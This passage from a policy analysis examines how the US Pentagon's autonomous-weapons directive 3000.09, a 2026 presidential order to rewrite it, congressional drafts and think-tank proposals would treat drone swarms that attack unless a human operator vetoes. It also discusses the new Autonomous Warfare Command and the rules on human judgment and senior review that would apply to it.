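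The Lieber Institute article suggests minimum procedures for reviewing targets and stricter control for high-risk uses. For a swarm with a human veto, the Army could apply this by making the drones wait to attack until the operator has opened the picture. The swarm would still be autonomous under the directive if the operator didn't have to approve the strike, but the lack of a veto would be better evidence of human judgment.

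In a town, a veto might not be enough, because civilians move in and out of danger within seconds and somebody has to decide that the expected harm is acceptable. If each dive counts as a separate attack, a commander's general approval of attacks on tanks doesn't cover that decision, and a consent scheme, in which a person approves each attack, fits the standard much better. The directive doesn't require a person to choose every target, but anyone who believes a person must will reject the veto swarm even in the desert, however long the operator has to veto.

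## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That period ended on September 3, but no new version had appeared in news coverage by December 6. The 2023 text is therefore almost certainly still in force, and a tank-hunting swarm with a human veto still needs the senior review.

### The evidence that the 2023 text still applies

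On August 13, 2026, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's online list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave January 25, 2023 as the date of 3000.09, with no changes and no related memos. Nobody has reported a new text in the months since. This is fairly strong evidence that none has been issued, because reporters and senators were watching for one and the department published both earlier versions.

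The department might have changed the directive without publishing the new version. The same list includes classified directives, one with a classified title. But the Secretary must tell the defense committees about any change to 3000.09 within 30 days, so if the department met the deadline for the update, the committees should have known about it by early October.

The president's memorandum did not itself amend the directive. The Department of Defense canceled the 2012 version when it issued the 2023 one, and the 2023 rules apply until the department replaces them in the same way. Nobody can sue over a missed deadline, because the memorandum creates no legally enforceable rights. The replacement may be listed as DoWD 3000.09, because the department now labels directives that it issues or changes "DoWD" instead of "DoDD".

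### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump's order is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated June 5, 2026. One sentence in the text published by the White House deals with the directive. The Secretary must issue an update and then review it every year, to keep up with AI and to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy on AI. The order contains no instructions about supervised weapons, exemptions, the senior review or human judgment.

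The general policy could support different rewrites. An official could justify dropping the senior review by citing the requirement that agencies eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", or justify keeping it by citing the requirement that AI systems be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. The memorandum criticizes earlier administrations for imposing "undue bureaucracy", but neither it nor the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) identifies anything wrong with the 2023 directive.

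The most relevant term for a veto swarm is "controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A veto swarm with a working radio link easily meets that definition. A swarm that gives no advance notice of its attacks also meets it, provided an operator can see the first explosions and order the other drones to stop. If the new directive used controllability as its test of human involvement, it would require less than a veto over each attack. But it would be stricter than the 2023 text in one respect, because that text lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises, while a swarm that kept attacking when its radio link was jammed would be hard to call controllable.

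The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose a company sold the Army a swarm that required an operator's consent for each attack, and kept the ability to shut the swarm down remotely if the Army switched to a veto. That arrangement would conflict with the memorandum. The company could still sell a swarm that had no veto mode, but a lasting rule that operators must consent would have to come from the department or Congress.

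An annual review would be a large change for a policy that the department has substantially revised only once since 2012. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, predicted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months, which would be a reason to revise it often. For a developer, though, the rules might change between the two rounds of senior review. If a swarm entered formal development in early 2028 and was ready for fielding in early 2031, the directive would have three annual reviews in between.

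### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) was worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The letter's six questions cover:

- how the new directive will prevent friendly fire, including from AI that only recommends targets;
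- whether adversaries plan to exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to get US forces excluded from allied territory;
- how the department is balancing speed against the danger that an enemy will manipulate these weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians;
- what protects civilians in countries that host US forces;
- whether the department has briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and how often;
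- which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm.

None of the questions mentions a veto, but several are relevant to one. Suppose a swarm hunts one model of tank, which an ally in the same area also uses. The software gives enemy and allied tanks the same label, and the operator has 20 seconds to tell them apart on an infrared picture, which may not show a painted flag. An enemy who wanted to cause an incident could put decoys around the allied tanks so that the operator ran out of time to check the real ones.

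Gallego asked for answers by June 26. When NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter, he had not received a reply, and none has become public since.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS in a statement that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that, according to Directive 3000.09, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require an operator in the loop, and such a requirement would prohibit veto swarms. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon. But if the people rewriting the directive also believe it contains this requirement, they could loosen other rules, thinking this one would remain as a safeguard.

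Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But reliability alone would not determine how much judgment a person must exercise. Horowitz thought Congress could help by passing a law that puts people at the center of decisions to use force.

### What the congressional committees proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted some rules on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that on June 10 the committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Much of the section on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft urges the department to "maximize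 uses" of the technology.

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The weapon's design must allow people to exercise it | The department must ensure that people exercise it |
| Human supervision | Optional for an autonomous weapon that passes the senior review | Required, with a way to intervene or terminate |
| Loss of normal control | General rules on failures | A fail-safe that enables manual control |
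| Records | Auditable methods and data, under the AI principles | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Senior review | Required by internal policy | Required by law |
| Waiver of the review | Allowed for urgent military need | Not addressed |

For a veto swarm, the most important change is the legal basis of the senior review. The Pentagon could now abolish the review by issuing a new directive, but only Congress could remove a review required by statute.

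The change to the judgment standard could also matter. If 40 drones announced targets at once and the operator looked at only two, showing that the swarm's design allowed judgment would no longer be enough. The Army would have to argue that the commander had exercised enough judgment about the other 38 targets before launch.

Supervision would become a minimum requirement instead of a category. A swarm that let operators cancel attacks would probably meet that requirement, but Horowitz's future missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, probably would not. The fail-safe requirement seems to favor drones that break off when jamming cuts the link, since an operator can't take manual control of a drone that receives no commands.

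The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A veto swarm could supply unusually good data for it. Suppose operators canceled 30 of 1,000 announced attacks because the targets were farm vehicles. If the department counted each cancellation as a near miss, testers would know that at least 3 percent of the announcements were wrong. The true figure might be higher, because the repository would not include mistakes that nobody ever noticed.

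The provisions still don't define how much judgment is enough. NOTUS observed that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve, and Liang describes requirements for supervision and termination but no minimum time for either. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

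The Senate committee did not address waivers, so it is unclear whether the existing waiver would survive, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. If it did, the Deputy Secretary could still exempt a veto swarm from a review that Congress had made compulsory.

The House Armed Services Committee's June 5 draft leaves much more to the Pentagon. It would require an updated policy within a year of enactment, with procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. For a veto swarm, these might be the commander who ordered the mission and the operator at the cancel button. Investigators would know whom to question after a bad strike, but the rule wouldn't require the operator to have looked at the target.

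Both texts were committee drafts, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final version of the fiscal 2027 act. Liang called passage of the Senate provisions uncertain, and Basumallik and colleagues warned that the final text could differ substantially.

### Treating the targeting software as a weapon

Other proposals would change the directive's definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that people still apply the term "autonomous weapon system" mainly to drones and munitions, although software that directs many drones may soon make the decision to strike. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

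They expect such software to spread because drones now need so many people. By their count, a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six people for each first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. At that rate, a swarm of 40 would need 120 to 240 people. With software to assign targets and coordinate the drones, one operator with a cancel button might be able to supervise all 40.

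The proposal would change little for a swarm whose drones carry their own targeting software, since the 2023 directive already treats such a swarm as autonomous if it attacks unless an operator vetoes the attack. It would matter more when one company makes the drones and another makes the software that commands them. If the command software finds 14 tanks, assigns a drone to each, and gives the operator 20 seconds to cancel, the drone maker could argue that its product only attacks the target it receives. The software company could argue that its product isn't a weapon because it carries no explosives.

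Both arguments are weak even now. No operator has selected the tanks, so the drones and software together select and engage targets without further intervention. But this isn't explicit in the 2023 text, and a program office that buys the two products separately might never ask how they work together. Under the CSIS definition, the command software would itself need the senior review if it attacked tanks subject only to a veto. Officials could then examine all the announcements that reach one operator, including those from several swarms at once.

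The memorandum gives this proposal some support. Bondar and Mande point out that NSPM-11 requires AI systems, as well as the munitions they direct, to be controllable.

A wider definition could also cause problems. Command software may serve many kinds of drone, some that need an operator's consent to attack and others that attack unless vetoed. Under the directive's rule on modes, one offensive veto mode could subject the whole software package to the senior review, even for units that used only the consent mode. Each new type of drone might then raise the question of whether the package needed another review. The CSIS paper recommends that the military start experimenting with autonomy immediately, but it doesn't discuss this burden.

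The paper's proposed definition covers agents that can select and engage targets, but the paper also says the directive would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That broader scope could include software that only recommends targets to a person. The narrower definition seems better for separating consent from a veto, because it excludes software that has to wait for an operator to choose.

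### Tighter definitions

Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, wants the Pentagon to keep the directive's basic structure but clarify parts of it, including the term "specific target group". Tan asks how tightly bound such a group must be, for example if a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

The definition would affect whether a developer needs to include a veto, but it would not change the category of a swarm that hunts any tank in an area. If a loose definition let drones search a whole valley for the remains of a formation, the swarm could count as semi-autonomous without a cancel button or senior review. A strict definition would prevent this.

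Tan doesn't propose any wording. The department could, for example, require that someone track a group continuously from selection to attack. Reviewers could check that fairly easily, but it would rule out some attacks on tanks that briefly drove behind a hill. A limit on distance and time would allow short gaps in tracking, but the drones might then attack a different tank that had entered the area.

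The other clarification concerns AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out several steps on their own. The company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which such programs would propose courses of action to commanders and help execute them. Tan considers it unclear where this fits among the directive's categories, and warns that autonomy may end up more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon.

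A veto could then apply to the whole mission. Suppose an AI agent plans a raid on a tank column and launches a swarm unless the commander objects within ten minutes. The human judgment standard should apply to the agent's decision to launch, because that decision is part of the use of force. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do "once activated", without specifying who activates it, so a developer might argue that the definition doesn't cover the launch decision. If neither the commander nor the operator responded, no person would have made a decision about the raid. The new directive could require a person to approve the launch of any swarm that doesn't need consent for each attack.

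### Who would field the swarms

While the directive's update is pending, the Pentagon is reorganizing the people who buy and use drones. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

Normally, services such as the Army buy weapons and train units, and combatant commands use them in operations. The new command would do some of both. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities" and quoted Hegseth's plan to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Engineers would work closely with troops to adapt drones quickly.

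Some centralization had already begun. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports a memo in which Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The department requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, 240 times as much, according to CSIS.

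If the new command both developed a veto swarm and used it in combat, it could set one minimum veto window for every service and keep records of operators' mistakes in one place. But it would also have to judge whether its own use of the swarm matched the testing and training it had done, while under orders to adapt quickly.

An offensive veto swarm bought by the new command would still need approval from the same senior officials, because the senior review depends on what a weapon does, regardless of who buys it. A rewritten directive could change that requirement. It would also have to make clear who is responsible for legal reviews when the new command buys the drones, since the 2023 text assigns those reviews to the military departments.

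It is less clear who would command a swarm in battle. Each service will set up a component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Senate committee's draft has a similar plan for a robotics command, which would develop doctrine and organize training but employ its forces through other combatant commands. In that arrangement, a regional commander might decide where to send the swarm while an operator from the robotics command held the veto. They would need to agree beforehand which of them was responsible for noticing a clinic or an allied tank.

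The command's target date for initial operation is October 1, 2027. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent gave the team preparing the command until December 4 to send guidance to the joint force, until December 31 to discuss the command's new authorities with Congress, and until January 7, 2027, to have the department's choice of commander ready for the president. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, so lawmakers could attach conditions on autonomous weapons. That leverage may be limited, because under the memo the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

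The October date applies to the command, not to any particular weapon. The command's approved mission covers unmanned capabilities in general, including drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target. A new offensive veto swarm would have to complete development, testing and both rounds of senior review in about ten months. Unless such a swarm is already well advanced or receives a waiver, the command's first drones probably won't need the review.
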